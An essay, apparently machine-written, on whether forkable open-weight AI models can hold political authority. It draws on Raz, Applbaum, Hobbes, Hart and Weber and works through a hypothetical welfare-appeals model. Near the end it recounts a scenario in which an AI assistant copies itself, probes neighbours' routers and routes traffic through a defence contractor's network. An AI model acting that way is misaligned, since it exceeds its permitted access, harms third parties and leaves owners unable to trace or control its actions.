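# Forkable open-weight models and the stability that political authority requires

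## Open weights, forks and the idea of an AI with a public mandate

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Political authority is the moral right to make decisions that bind others. Both matter to a proposal for government by AI. The argument is that public agencies already use automated systems in tax, welfare and policing, so citizens should at least choose the values those systems learn. Under the proposal, a model trained on those values could then hold public power itself. It would have a mandate, which is what citizens have authorised a power-holder to do and can hold it to.

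If the public chooses an AI's values, publishing its weights seems natural, because people should be able to inspect the result. But published weights also let anyone retrain a copy to different values, and critics infer that no single stable agent exists to hold authority. Defenders of an AI with a public mandate answer that authority belongs to an office, whatever software fills it. Others care less about the office and value the freedom to copy and alter models as a protection against concentrated power.

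### What publishing weights allows

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with a fixed set of other numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions improve. No programmer writes a line such as "favour the claimant when in doubt". Any values a model has are spread across billions of weights, and nobody can find them simply by reading the file.

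*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model whose larger version has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using up to 4,096 graphics processors. Someone who downloads the finished file can run the model on their own machines, under whatever instructions they like, without repeating any of this work. They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further to change how it behaves. To do this, they collect examples of the answers they want, or rankings of better and worse answers, and continue adjusting the weights from where the developer stopped. Experiments discussed later examine how far this changes a model's values.

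An altered copy of an open-weight model is a fork, the software developers' term for a version of a published project that develops separately from the original. Forkability means that anyone can make a fork at any time. The publisher has no technical means of recalling the copies.

In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call published weights "inert" until someone supplies computing power, further training and an interface, and say that only a few actors can currently supply these at scale. So although anyone may fork a large model, fewer people can run a fork for a whole country.

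Open weights are not full open source, and most publishers of weights release little about the training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call a model fully open when its data, code and training recipes are published too, so that outsiders can audit each step or rebuild the model. Citizens can test how a model with a public mandate behaves using its weights alone, but they need the other materials to check which principles went into it. Tan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models, which the company has described as open source, contains restrictive terms and allows Meta to revoke it. A licence can make a fork unlawful, but downloaded copies still work.

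People can use a closed model only through a company's service. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send and receive text. Some companies let customers fine-tune a copy on the company's terms. The company can still change or withdraw the model whenever it chooses.

### Power, expertise and authority

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar starts from a simple notion of power, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can harm or benefit him directly, change his options, or change what he believes and wants. Her power grows with the size of the effects, the share of Bob's life they reach, and the number of people she has power over.

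Lazar argues that whether a computer system can have power in this sense depends on who controls it. If the people who design or deploy a system control it effectively, the power is theirs and the system is a tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale that escape their control, the system itself may exercise power. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT are fairly clear cases of systems that do. This seems to conflict with his own test, since the company behind a chatbot can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. Much of the later dispute about mandates comes back to this point, because a model that someone else controls seems a poor candidate for holding a mandate.

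Authority is a claim about what someone has the right to do, while power is a fact about what they can do to others. A gang that runs a housing estate has a great deal of power over the tenants but no authority. A court may have authority even if the government ignores its rulings and it has very little power.

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule. An old argument for rule by the wise holds that because some people know better than others what a state should do, they should rule. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that her patient ought to stop smoking, but she cannot order him to. Estlund adds that the gap between expertise and authority is hard to close in politics, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are and a justification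 for ruling over them has to be one they could all accept. By the same reasoning, even if an AI model decided welfare appeals more accurately than any human tribunal, someone would still have to show why the losing claimant must accept its ruling.

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to decide correctly. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to it fail against an AI that outperforms every human, alone or together. His own objection is that any epistocracy, human or machine, denies a people adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. If he is right, accuracy alone could never justify AI rule. One attraction of the democratic route is that citizens who had written the principles a model applies might claim part of such a record.

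### Choosing a model's values in public

The design of the first attempt to take that route with a working language model still shapes the discussion. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked members of the American public to write a model's principles. They built on Constitutional AI, a technique that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. An AI compares possible answers against instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training pushes the model towards the answers that fit best.

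Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. On a modified version of the online platform Polis, the participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not carry out, which left 275. They then had to decide which rules counted as the public's. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement $s$ received a score for agreement across the groups $G$:

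$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so low agreement in one group can keep a statement out of the public constitution. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one accept a rule. About three quarters of all participants favour it, because the larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller, but it scores only 0.38. The effective cut-off was 0.723, which the researchers set so that the public constitution held 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

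They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Some of their answers differed in ways that fit their constitutions. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model set out the evidence that it was real, and the other declined to answer.

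This is decent evidence that public input can affect a model's behaviour, but it falls well short of a mandate. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model obeys its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. That may be tolerable in a chatbot, but it is a serious gap in anything that settles disputes, because hard cases are mostly conflicts between principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, whose results govern users who disagreed. The scoring formula reduces this problem for opinion groups but not for a lone dissenter. Elected governments also bind dissenters, but they claim a right to do so that a panel of survey participants lacks.

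The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, tries to supply something closer to that right. He starts from the premise that rulers cannot police every act, so they depend on voluntary cooperation, which people give when they believe that power is rightful. He argues that AI lacks two supports for this belief, because its reasoning is opaque and it belongs to no political community whose shared judgement could back its decisions. A company that writes its own constitution for a model can help with the first problem by showing the general principles, but it does little about the second.

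Abiri would have the public write the constitution. Public education would come first, followed by hearings and online consultations to gather proposals. A small group of experts, officials and representatives would then draft the text in private, where bargaining is easier, and return it to the public for ratification, perhaps by referendum. Developers would have to train every model in the country above a certain size or capability on the result, whether a ministry or a private firm ran it. Special "AI courts" would hear complaints and build up a body of decided cases. Because constantly retraining deployed models would be too expensive, those cases would mostly shape the next generation of models. The law would protect developers who comply or fine those who do not, and independent auditors would check how models behave.

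Abiri calls this a thought experiment and states its premises, including that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. He concedes that individual decisions would stay opaque, and he thinks that even a publicly accountable model could not take part in a community's debate about its own laws. His constitution also binds all large models in a country and does not appoint any of them to a role. The proposal that a particular model should hold power under a mandate goes a step further than Abiri does, and much further than Huang and colleagues do.

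### Apertus, a public model without public power

Switzerland has built a model of roughly the kind such a scheme would need. The country's two federal institutes of technology, in Lausanne and Zurich, and its national supercomputing centre jointly develop Apertus through the Swiss AI Initiative, which publishes the weights, data, code and methods. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, justified it by saying that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*.

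For contentious moral and political topics, the developers trained Apertus on a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles. They drafted it themselves from constitutional traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building, then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Among those with an opinion, average agreement was 97.3 per cent. This shows only limited public approval, because few people object to clear answers or to preventing harm, and the respondents could neither amend the text nor vote it down. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they plan to open the charter to wider participation.

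Apertus also makes no decisions about people, as far as published accounts show. Article 10 of the charter requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans". The best-documented government use of the model is translation. The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version to translate documents in-house, the Swiss AI Initiative reported in March 2026, and any power involved stays with the officials who issue them.

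Ticino's translator is a fork of Apertus, and anyone who downloads the model can make another. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks limit the model's competitiveness. More than ten providers host it. Version 1.5 came out in July 2026, and version 2.0, already in training, should follow in 2027. The developers expect such changes and advise against deploying the model without extensive further alignment for the particular use. It hardly matters which copy is the real Apertus, because no public power is at stake.

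### A model that decides benefit appeals

Suppose a country's parliament passes a law that lets an AI model decide appeals against refusals of welfare benefits. A citizens' assembly of 500 people chosen by lot adopts the principles for training the model. One principle is that a missed appointment is never sufficient reason to stop a payment. The government publishes the weights. The law entitles one version, the official version, to decide appeals. A tribunal agency is its operator, which means it runs the model and controls its instructions and hardware. A woman who lost her disability benefit after missing a medical assessment appeals, and the model restores it.

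Four things can then happen to the published weights.

- A welfare charity fine-tunes a copy to help claimants prepare their appeals. This is a private variant, a fork that someone uses without claiming public power for it.
- A regional government decides that the official version has been too generous, retrains a copy, and declares that its copy is the one faithful to the assembly and that its rulings count. This is a rival version, a fork that some body puts forward as the rightful official one.
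- Someone breaks into the agency's servers and swaps in a copy that refuses more appeals. Claimants receive letters on the usual paper. This is an impostor, a fork passed off as the official version.
- After three years the agency, using a power that the law gives it, replaces the model with a newer one. This is a successor, a later version adopted in place of the official one by the body entitled to do so.

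An impostor and a legitimate successor might have identical weights and differ only in who installed them and by what right, which inspecting the weights alone would not reveal.

Whether any of this threatens the model's authority depends on what "stable" means. The word has at least three senses here, two of which are constancy and uniqueness. Constancy means that the values stay the same, so the woman who missed her assessment would win next year for the reason she won this year. A successor can break constancy lawfully, and an impostor breaks it in secret. Uniqueness means that there is only one contender for the power to decide. The rival version undermines uniqueness even if its values differ only slightly from the official ones, because a claimant with two contradictory rulings needs to know which one counts. The charity's private variant doesn't affect uniqueness as long as nobody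 treats its advice as a ruling.

Answerability means that someone can be made to answer for the decisions. It can fail even when the other two hold. If the agency never changes a weight and no rival ever appears, the model could still wrongly refuse a man's appeal. The agency might tell him that the model decided, and the engineers might say that they followed the principles of an assembly that disbanded years ago. He would then have nobody to take to court.

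## The case that a forkable model cannot hold political authority

No published work appears to set out the whole argument against giving authority to a model that anyone can fork. Its parts come from separate writings on legitimate government, law and representation, most of them older than any open-weight model. Assembled, they run as follows:

1. Political authority needs a bearer, meaning some person or body that people can identify, that acts coherently over time, and that citizens can hold to a mandate.
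2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, indefinitely many altered versions can exist, all descended from the same file.
3. Nothing in the weights singles out one of these versions as the bearer.
4. So a model with published weights is no bearer, and it cannot hold political authority.

Two recent works come close to arguing that a forkable model cannot hold political authority, but neither draws that conclusion. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that without reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration, rule by algorithm becomes "governance by no one". His subject is whether people believe that power is rightful, and the problems he lists are opaque systems, private companies and automation inside the state. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how one release becomes a family of models that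 the developer no longer controls, but their concern is dangerous capabilities.

That conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that if nothing in the weights singles out a bearer of authority, nothing outside them does either. The argument fails unless its defenders can show that this assumption is true, but this problem matters only if authority needs a bearer.

### Why authority would need a bearer

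*Authority, Law and Morality* (1985), an essay by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, gives the best support for the claim that people must be able to identify the bearer of authority. Raz thinks of an authority as standing between people and their reasons for acting. It weighs those reasons and issues a directive, which people follow instead of weighing the reasons themselves. He infers two conditions that anything must meet to be able to claim authority, whether or not the claim is justified. The first is that a directive must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of how its subjects ought to behave. The second, known as the identification condition, is that the subjects must be able to identify the directive without going back to the reasons it was meant to settle.

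A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) explains the identification condition with two farmers who own a plot together. They agree to divide it fairly but disagree about what fairness requires, so they ask an arbitrator, who tells them to divide it in a fair and equitable manner. This does not settle their disagreement. A useful arbitrator would tell them to split the land midway between the boundary fences, which they could do without arguing about fairness again.

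Forks raise the same difficulty. In the benefits example, suppose people had to settle the regional government's rival claim by asking which version applies the assembly's principles better. If one version accepted a claimant and the other refused her, she would have to work out for herself what the principles imply in her case. She appealed because she needed someone else to do that. Faithfulness to the mandate may be a good reason for parliament to choose a version, but claimants can't use it to recognise which version parliament chose.

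Raz's demand that a directive be someone's view is a problem for AI rulings in general. He argues that an authority has not directed everything that its directives entail, so a ruling is not the assembly's view merely because the assembly chose the principles. His analogy is a mathematician who proves that a famous conjecture is true if and only if the solution to a certain equation is positive. If somebody else solves the equation fifty years later, the first mathematician still has not proved the conjecture. Similarly, if the 500 members of the assembly never considered claimants who conceal a small inheritance, a ruling against one of them is not the assembly's view, even if it follows from the principles.

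It must then be the view of the model or of the tribunal agency. The agency qualifies easily, because Raz lets the "someone" be a collective body whose view differs from those of its members. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter discusses another possibility in a post on his blog Leiter Reports, *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010). One of his students pointed out that when officials share a practice of treating certain standards as law, the practice expresses their view of what should count as law. Officials who treat a model's rulings as binding might express a view in the same way. But Leiter adds that this covers only the practice, and that a particular norm valid under it may still express nobody's judgement. The same may be true of a ruling that no official has read, whether the model's weights are secret or public.

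Ordinary law also has trouble meeting Raz's conditions. A ban on "cruel and unusual punishment" sends people back to their own moral reasons, much as the useless arbitrator did, and judges regularly add to the texts they interpret. Philosophical Disquisitions finds Raz's case not fully persuasive without a better theory of interpretation. Critics of forkable models can rely on a weaker condition, that people must be able to tell official rulings from unofficial ones.

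### Acting as one

The demand for coherence comes from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who holds in *Legitimacy* (2019) that a government rules legitimately only if it is a free group agent made up of free citizens. A group agent is a group that can consider reasons, choose in light of them and carry out its choice. Lefkowitz explains in his review of the book that the government must also protect its citizens' freedom over time and count them as members of the group.

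Applbaum derives three principles from this. Liberty requires secure basic rights, and equality requires an equal say in choosing who governs. The agency principle requires a government's actions to reflect its decisions and its decisions to reflect its reasons. He calls a government that fails this principle wanton, and thinks rule by "incoherent, inconstant, and incontinent rulers" is now the greatest threat to established democracies.

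If "the model" means the whole family of versions, it is such a ruler. The official version restores a benefit, the region's copy refuses it, and no process reconciles their reasons, so the family makes no common decisions for its actions to reflect. But the official version alone may be coherent, and a private variant such as the charity's does not change that. The agency principle counts against rule by several versions at once. It also counts against an impostor, because the letters that go out no longer reflect what the tribunal agency decided. It has no obvious force against a version merely because other versions could exist.

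Applbaum also requires that no other agent dominate a free group agent. The model would probably fail this condition whether or not its weights are public, because an operator that can rewrite its instructions or switch it off dominates it. On his terms, the natural candidate for authority is the government as a whole, with the model as one part of it.

Thomas Hobbes connected authority with unity in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he distinguishes an actor, who speaks or acts for someone else, from the author, who owns those words and actions. He argues that a multitude becomes one person when one representative acts for all its members. The unity lies in the representative, because the people themselves remain many. An assembly can be the representative if it can reach a single answer, for example by majority vote. A body of three or more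 in which every member holds a veto often cannot reach one, and Hobbes says that it is no representative at all.

If two versions of a model ruled on the same appeal and disagreed, there would be no majority, and the state would have both granted and refused the benefit. Parliament could let the original refusal stand unless both versions agreed to overturn it. Hobbes noted that a tie can settle a case when there is a default, as when equal votes acquit a defendant. But under that rule, the region could defeat any appeal by training its copy to reject it.

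Hobbes also held that when someone acts on authority he does not have, the act binds only him, and that anyone who deals with a representative without knowing his authority does so at his own risk. So a ruling from an impostor copy of the model would bind nobody except, perhaps, whoever planted the copy. That is hard on a claimant, who cannot inspect the agency's servers. It is harder still because Hobbes always assumes a human actor who can be held responsible. He allowed an overseer to represent a bridge or a hospital, but he denied that such things could be authors or authorise anyone. When software acts for people and exceeds its commission, no human actor is responsible unless the law names one.

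### Keeping a promise

A single, coherent ruler can still ignore what citizens asked for. In *Rethinking Representation*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2003) calls the traditional form of representation promissory. Candidates make promises at an election, and voters later judge whether they kept them. Voters use their power at the election to influence what the representative does in office, so whoever made the promise has to be there to keep it.

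In the benefits example, the assembly's principles serve as the promise. If someone retrains the model a year later, it is not obvious that the retrained version has promised anything. There would be equally good reason to say that a copy the region trained from the same file had inherited the promise.

Mansbridge also describes newer forms of representation, including a "gyroscopic" form in which voters pick somebody whose own convictions will lead them to act as the voters would wish, with little need for sanctions. A model with publicly chosen values resembles this kind of representative more than it resembles a politician who keeps promises for fear of losing. This gives the model's defenders limited help, since Mansbridge finds that none of the newer forms meets the criteria for democratic accountability that go with promises, although each has criteria of its own. Choosing a ruler for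 its convictions also makes sense only if the convictions last, so retraining would do even more damage to this form of representation.

The demand for a mandate is also hard to reconcile with Applbaum's view of legislators. As Lefkowitz reports, Applbaum thinks they must be free to decide which ends to pursue and have no duty to pursue whatever their constituents think best, because a government that merely followed instructions would have no agency. A model that applied the assembly's principles to the letter would be easy to hold to its mandate but would fall short as a free agent. If it revised the principles for good reasons, it would act more freely but be harder to hold to its mandate. Human legislators face the same tension, so it is unfair to expect a model to avoid it.

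Raz and Applbaum mean different things by a right to rule. Raz's authority gives people a reason that replaces their own. Applbaum's legitimate government has a moral power to impose and enforce legal duties that citizens may sometimes have no moral duty to obey. Lefkowitz objects that this treats citizens as people who merely want to avoid penalties. In *Legitimacy Revisited* (2024), replying to another critic, Kjarsten Mikalsen, Applbaum acknowledges that free group agency ordinarily supports a duty to obey. The case against forkable models can be made on either meaning, because a woman who has lost her benefit needs to know which ruling is official even if it only exposes her to enforcement and does not oblige her.

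### One file, many versions

The least controversial part of the argument is that published weights yield many versions. Toh and Jain describe how people fine-tune a model, strip out its safeguards, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines or connect it to tools, then upload the results for others to alter. They point to millions of models on public repositories, a substantial share of which derive from comparatively few releases. They argue that a developer's evaluation of the original model reveals little about its derivatives, and that attribution and accountability weaken with each round of uploading.

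It is harder to hold anyone answerable for an open-weight model's rulings, even when no one has bad intentions. *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, describes how one organisation may create such a model, a repository host it, another team fine-tune it, and a fourth party build it into a product. A claimant who receives a wrong ruling could find that each of them controlled only part of what went wrong.

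Closed models have versions too, including those that customers fine-tune, but Toh and Jain note that the provider can detect abuse and stop it. So the difference between open and closed models is who can make new versions and whether anyone can withdraw them.

Copies harm a model's authority when somebody claims power for one or passes it off as official, so the argument should not rest on the number of possible copies. Suppose a government keeps its model secret, and a thief posts the weights online. If possible copies were enough to remove authority, the model would lose its authority overnight, although it would give the same rulings the next morning, on the same servers and under the same law. Hardly anyone would accept that. The theft makes such claims easier but does not by itself cause them.

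The claim that nothing in the weights singles out one version needs qualifying, because anyone can compute a short fingerprint from the file that the government first published and check whether a copy matches it exactly. But a match shows only that the copy is unaltered. An exact copy that the regional government runs under its own instructions would pass the check, and the agency's lawful successor would fail it. Descent is no better as a test, since every fork descends from the same file. Comparing values means asking which version best fits the assembly's principles, which leaves the claimant with the same problem as in the case of the farmers and their arbitrator.

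### Would an ordinary government pass?

The philosopher Matthew Lampert argues in *Persons, Agents and Wantons* (2024) that any competent group agent must be a wanton. This gives some reason to think that no government has ever met Applbaum's standard. If none has, a model's failure to meet it cannot show that the model is specially unfit to rule.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a being that has desires, and may be clever at satisfying them, but does not care which of them moves it to act. A smoker who wishes her craving did not control her is not a wanton, even when she gives in, because she cares which desire moves her.

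In an earlier version of the paper, *Persons, Agents, and Machines*, Lampert starts from the premise that a group has a mind of its own only if its procedures do more than add up its members' opinions. For example, if a committee accepts one claim and accepts that a second follows from it, a consistency rule can commit the committee to the second claim even if most members reject it. Designers can write this rationality into an institution, but Lampert argues that reflection is different, because a group has desires only once it has adopted them as decisions. Members may wish the group wanted something else, but that wish belongs to them, not to the group. The group's desires can change from one day to the next, but the group cannot stand back from them, so Lampert compares an independent institution to a chess-playing computer.

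If he is right, the critics must either say that no government has authority or give up the demand for a free group agent, and with it much of their support for the claim that authority needs a bearer. Lampert gives up the demand. He would judge an institution by whether it serves the right purposes, above all protecting people's rights, and he regards altering one as a practical matter, like improving a machine. On that view, a model that decides appeals is no odder a candidate for public power than a welfare ministry, and forks would matter only if they interfered with its work.

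I think this goes too fast in one place.

A parliament that binds itself to a balanced budget, knowing that it will be tempted to overspend, seems to have a view about which of its desires should win. Lampert could answer that the budget rule is just another decision, and that ranking desires is not the same as caring about them. Even if that answer works, it applies more to Frankfurt's idea of a wanton than to Applbaum's working test. A government can act on its decisions and give reasons for them without any inner life, and Lampert accepts that groups can be rational agents. Some governments pass Applbaum's test and others fail it, so the critics can keep using it if they stop talking about free moral agents. A well-run model might pass it too.

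Change over time causes the critics more trouble. Parliaments change members at elections, and countries amend their constitutions. Nobody thinks a parliament loses its authority because its members differ from those of ten years ago. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes observes that monarchs and whole assemblies die, so a state needs an "artificial eternity of life", which people call the right of succession. Acting coherently over time therefore cannot mean staying the same inside, and a lawful successor model is not suspect merely because its weights are new.

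Applbaum argues that no government can be legitimate from its first day, and gives Libya's self-appointed National Transitional Council as an example. On his account, legitimacy grows as the processes that turn citizens into a group agent develop, so a government could build up a long record while replacing its model every year.

The comparison with parliaments has limits. When voters replace a parliament, they also renew its mandate. In the benefits example, the agency installs a new version after three years without any assembly meeting, and that version takes over a promise it was never asked to make. Parliaments also change the law in public, while a new version of a model may treat thousands of claimants differently without anyone having decided that it should. Abiri's proposed remedies for AI in general include public rulebooks and stable logs of changes, which would make such shifts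 easier to notice. A successor needs a lawful route into its role and probably a fresh check against the mandate, and neither is a property of its weights.

### What is left of the argument

Without the claims about numbers of copies, free agents and unchanging values, the critics have a shorter argument:

1. People must be able to tell which version's rulings bind them without first deciding whether the rulings are right.
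2. No property of the weights can tell them this.
3. So something other than the weights must settle which version rules.
4. Whoever settles it has power over the model, and to that extent the authority is not the model's own.

This argument is better than the original. It avoids Lampert's criticism because it makes no claim about what a group agent must be like, and it is consistent with lawful changes of ruler. It is more pressing for open models, since a region or a party can easily produce a plausible rival from the published file. But it also applies to secret models, because an agency with the only copy can still replace it with another model.

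The last step is the most open to challenge. A president who appoints a judge for life does not share in her authority and cannot recall her over a ruling he dislikes, whereas an agency that may replace its model at any time has much more control over it. The model's remaining authority depends on how far the law restricts whoever chooses the version. Defenders of an AI with a public mandate reply that the law can attach authority to an office and name the version that fills it.

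### A closed model in public hands, or no ruling AI

Some people who accept the shorter argument may conclude that the state should own the ruling model and keep its weights secret so that nobody can make a rival from them. Others may conclude that no AI should rule.

The argument for public ownership of AI was originally about companies. In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), the political theorist Markus Furendal starts from how few people decide what kind of AI to build. In 2023 industry released 108 models and academia 28. He cites estimates that Google's first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost around $900 to train in 2017, and that its flagship model of 2023 cost around $190 million. Voters have not authorised the people who run these firms. Furendal argues that democratic legitimacy requires representation and accountability, so it is not enough for the firms'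 interests to happen to match the public's.

Furendal doesn't dismiss regulation, the usual answer, but he worries that AI companies could become strong enough to undermine it, by lobbying or because governments compete for their investment. He finds the case for collective ownership most compelling here, since taxing and redistributing the profits would leave the companies' power intact. The reasoning is stronger for a model that decides appeals, because a company that owned the official version could alter or withdraw it and would hold a share of public power without any mandate.

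Furendal mentions that public ownership could take the form of state-run AI enterprises that act on a mandate from voters, a public alternative to commercial products, research projects on the scale of CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) or outright nationalisation. Critics say that public ownership would stifle innovation. He replies that private research already depends on public funding, that a large public project could attract talent, and that citizens should have a say in how fast the technology develops. The reply about talent is the least convincing, because Ibrahim found weaknesses on key tasks even in Apertus, a serious public effort.

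These arguments do not support keeping weights secret. One of Furendal's proposals is to award public prizes and make the winning models freely available, and the Swiss institutions that built Apertus publish its weights. Writers such as Toh and Jain give reasons for keeping weights closed: an operator that serves a single evaluated model can monitor its use, correct its faults and retire it, and people use the same model that evaluators tested. Toh and Jain want this treatment for the most capable systems and would leave low-risk ones open. A tribunal agency would also benefit from closed weights because no outsider could use the official weights to build a convincing rival.

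Closing the weights would keep the model unique, at least until somebody leaked them, but it would reduce public scrutiny and do little to keep the model constant or answerable. A government could quietly retrain the model before an election to refuse more claims, and outsiders could detect this only from the pattern of rulings. Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership where the state is not under democratic control. Independent auditors with access to the weights would reduce the danger, provided that the government did not choose them.

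The critics' argument also applies to a closed model. If the weights cannot determine which version rules, a ministry that keeps them in a vault determines it by choosing what goes into the vault. The ministry then holds the authority and the model is its instrument, which is how Lazar would classify any system that people effectively control. So the critics have better grounds for concluding that no AI should rule, and that models should at most advise officials who decide. That position has its own weakness, because an official who signs whatever the model recommends has little real authority. To defend the closed model as a ruler in its own right, its supporters would have to show that it could hold power on terms the ministry cannot change at will.

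## The case that authority belongs to an office, not to a set of weights

Defenders of an AI with a public mandate can agree that nothing in a file of weights shows which version has authority. Nothing in a judge's brain makes her a judge either. She holds an office, a position whose powers and duties the law defines and which different people can fill in turn. If she keeps writing judgments after she retires, they bind nobody. Statutes work in much the same way. Anyone can download an act of parliament, delete a section and post the result online, but that doesn't repeal the section, and a court will still consult the official text.

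On this view, retraining a copy of a public model is like editing a copy of a statute. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an edited statute does nothing until somebody applies it, while a retrained model could decide thousands of appeals overnight. Defenders therefore need to explain what separates an authoritative ruling from one that only looks the same. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the sociologist Max Weber provide most of the explanation.

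### How officials recognise a ruling

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues against the theory that law consists of orders from a sovereign whom people habitually obey. He imagines that King Rex I dies and his son, Rex II, takes the throne. Nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying Rex II, so on that theory his first order would not be law. In practice it would be law at once, because people already accept a rule about who succeeds to the throne.

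Hart's "rule of recognition" is the rule officials use to identify the law. In a modern state it ranks several sources, such as a constitution, acts of the legislature and decisions of the courts. A judge who applies an act checks where it came from and doesn't have to think it wise. The rule exists because officials use it as a shared standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it. Hart compared asking whether the rule is itself valid to asking whether the metre bar in Paris, the standard for every other measure, was itself correct.

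In the benefits example, the woman who missed her medical assessment can trace the ruling to a version of the model, that version to the act that names it, and the act to the parliament that passed it. She can do this without asking whether the ruling is right, so the arrangement meets Raz's identification condition. A fork fails at the first step, even if it would have decided her case better.

In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, Weber describes a type of authority typical of modern states. People obey an impersonal legal order, and they obey an official only within the powers that this order gives her. She doesn't own her post and can't sell it or leave it to her children. Weber contrasts this with charismatic authority, where followers obey a leader for extraordinary personal qualities. When such a leader dies, succession is a serious problem because nobody can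 be sure who has inherited those qualities.

People who fear that forks will take away a model's authority treat the model as a charismatic leader, whose right to rule comes from its own values. Supporters of the democratic route encourage this fear when they say that a model deserves power because the public chose its values. On Weber's account, they should say that those values were the reason for appointing the model, and that its authority comes from the office. A copy with the same values would not have that authority, just as a candidate with the same qualifications as a judge does not have the judge's authority.

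The private variant is no problem for this argument, because the charity doesn't claim any public power for its copy. A law professor who publishes her own view of a case likewise takes no authority from the court. But if ten thousand people gave up their appeals because the copy wrongly predicted that they would lose, they would be as badly off as if the official version had refused them. The charity would be responsible for the bad advice, and the official version would keep all its authority.

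A private variant threatens that authority only when officials give its output official effect. For example, an overworked caseworker at the tribunal agency might run files through the charity's copy and sign whatever it suggests, so that an undesignated model would in effect be deciding appeals.

### What a designating law would have to settle

Designation means that a law names the version entitled to decide. In the benefits example, parliament could not identify that version by its weights alone, because the same weights can give different rulings under different instructions. An operator who added the sentence "treat missed appointments strictly" would change the outcomes. The act would therefore need to cover the weights, the standing instructions, the software settings and any databases the model consults, and a change to any of these would make a new version. Checking that the agency's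 servers run the named version is a separate, technical problem.

The act would name the tribunal agency as operator and limit its powers. For instance, it might let the agency run and suspend the model but not rewrite the model's instructions. It could also require the offices that pay benefits to act only on rulings with the agency's digital signature. If the regional government then announced rulings from its rival version, they would not start or stop any payments.

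Claimants need a way to appeal that doesn't go back to the same model, which would probably repeat its mistake. A claimant might have 28 days to ask a human tribunal to look at the facts again, and could then appeal to a court on points of law.

Rules for replacement are harder to draft. Before a successor takes over, the agency could run it on several thousand old appeals and publish every type of case whose outcome changes. Parliament, or a new citizens' assembly, would then vote. The act must also cover failed votes and appeals pending on the day of the change. One option is to keep the old version until a vote succeeds and to send each appeal to the version in force when the claimant filed it. Without a default of this kind, the office could fall vacant, which would give rivals an opportunity.

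Finally, the act must specify who is responsible for errors. The simplest rule is that the agency pays arrears and compensation for every wrongful refusal, so that the claimant never has to work out which engineer or instruction caused it.

The impostor's decisions need a separate rule, since on Hobbes's view its letters would be worthless to the claimants who received them. Courts in common-law countries, however, often uphold the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office even though the appointment was defective. This is called the de facto officer doctrine. The US Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) that it cannot apply where the office itself does not exist. By that reasoning it couldn't validate the regional government's rulings, since no law gave the region an office for deciding appeals. It is also doubtful whether the doctrine would cover a copy that a burglar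 installed. Parliament could remove that doubt by requiring the agency to honour any benefit that an impostor granted and to rehear every appeal that it refused. The agency would then bear the cost of failing to guard its servers.

### Counting AIs that copy themselves

Lawyers are starting to face the same problem in commerce, where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without a human approving each step) can multiply within seconds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source models to probe nearby routers. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something calling itself a particular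 build of the assistant approved the route, but nobody claims that build and the small models no longer exist.

Thin identity, in their terms, ties each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Tying an AI's actions to a human is difficult partly because people who use agents have a reason to hide the connection, and a new copy of an agent costs almost nothing.

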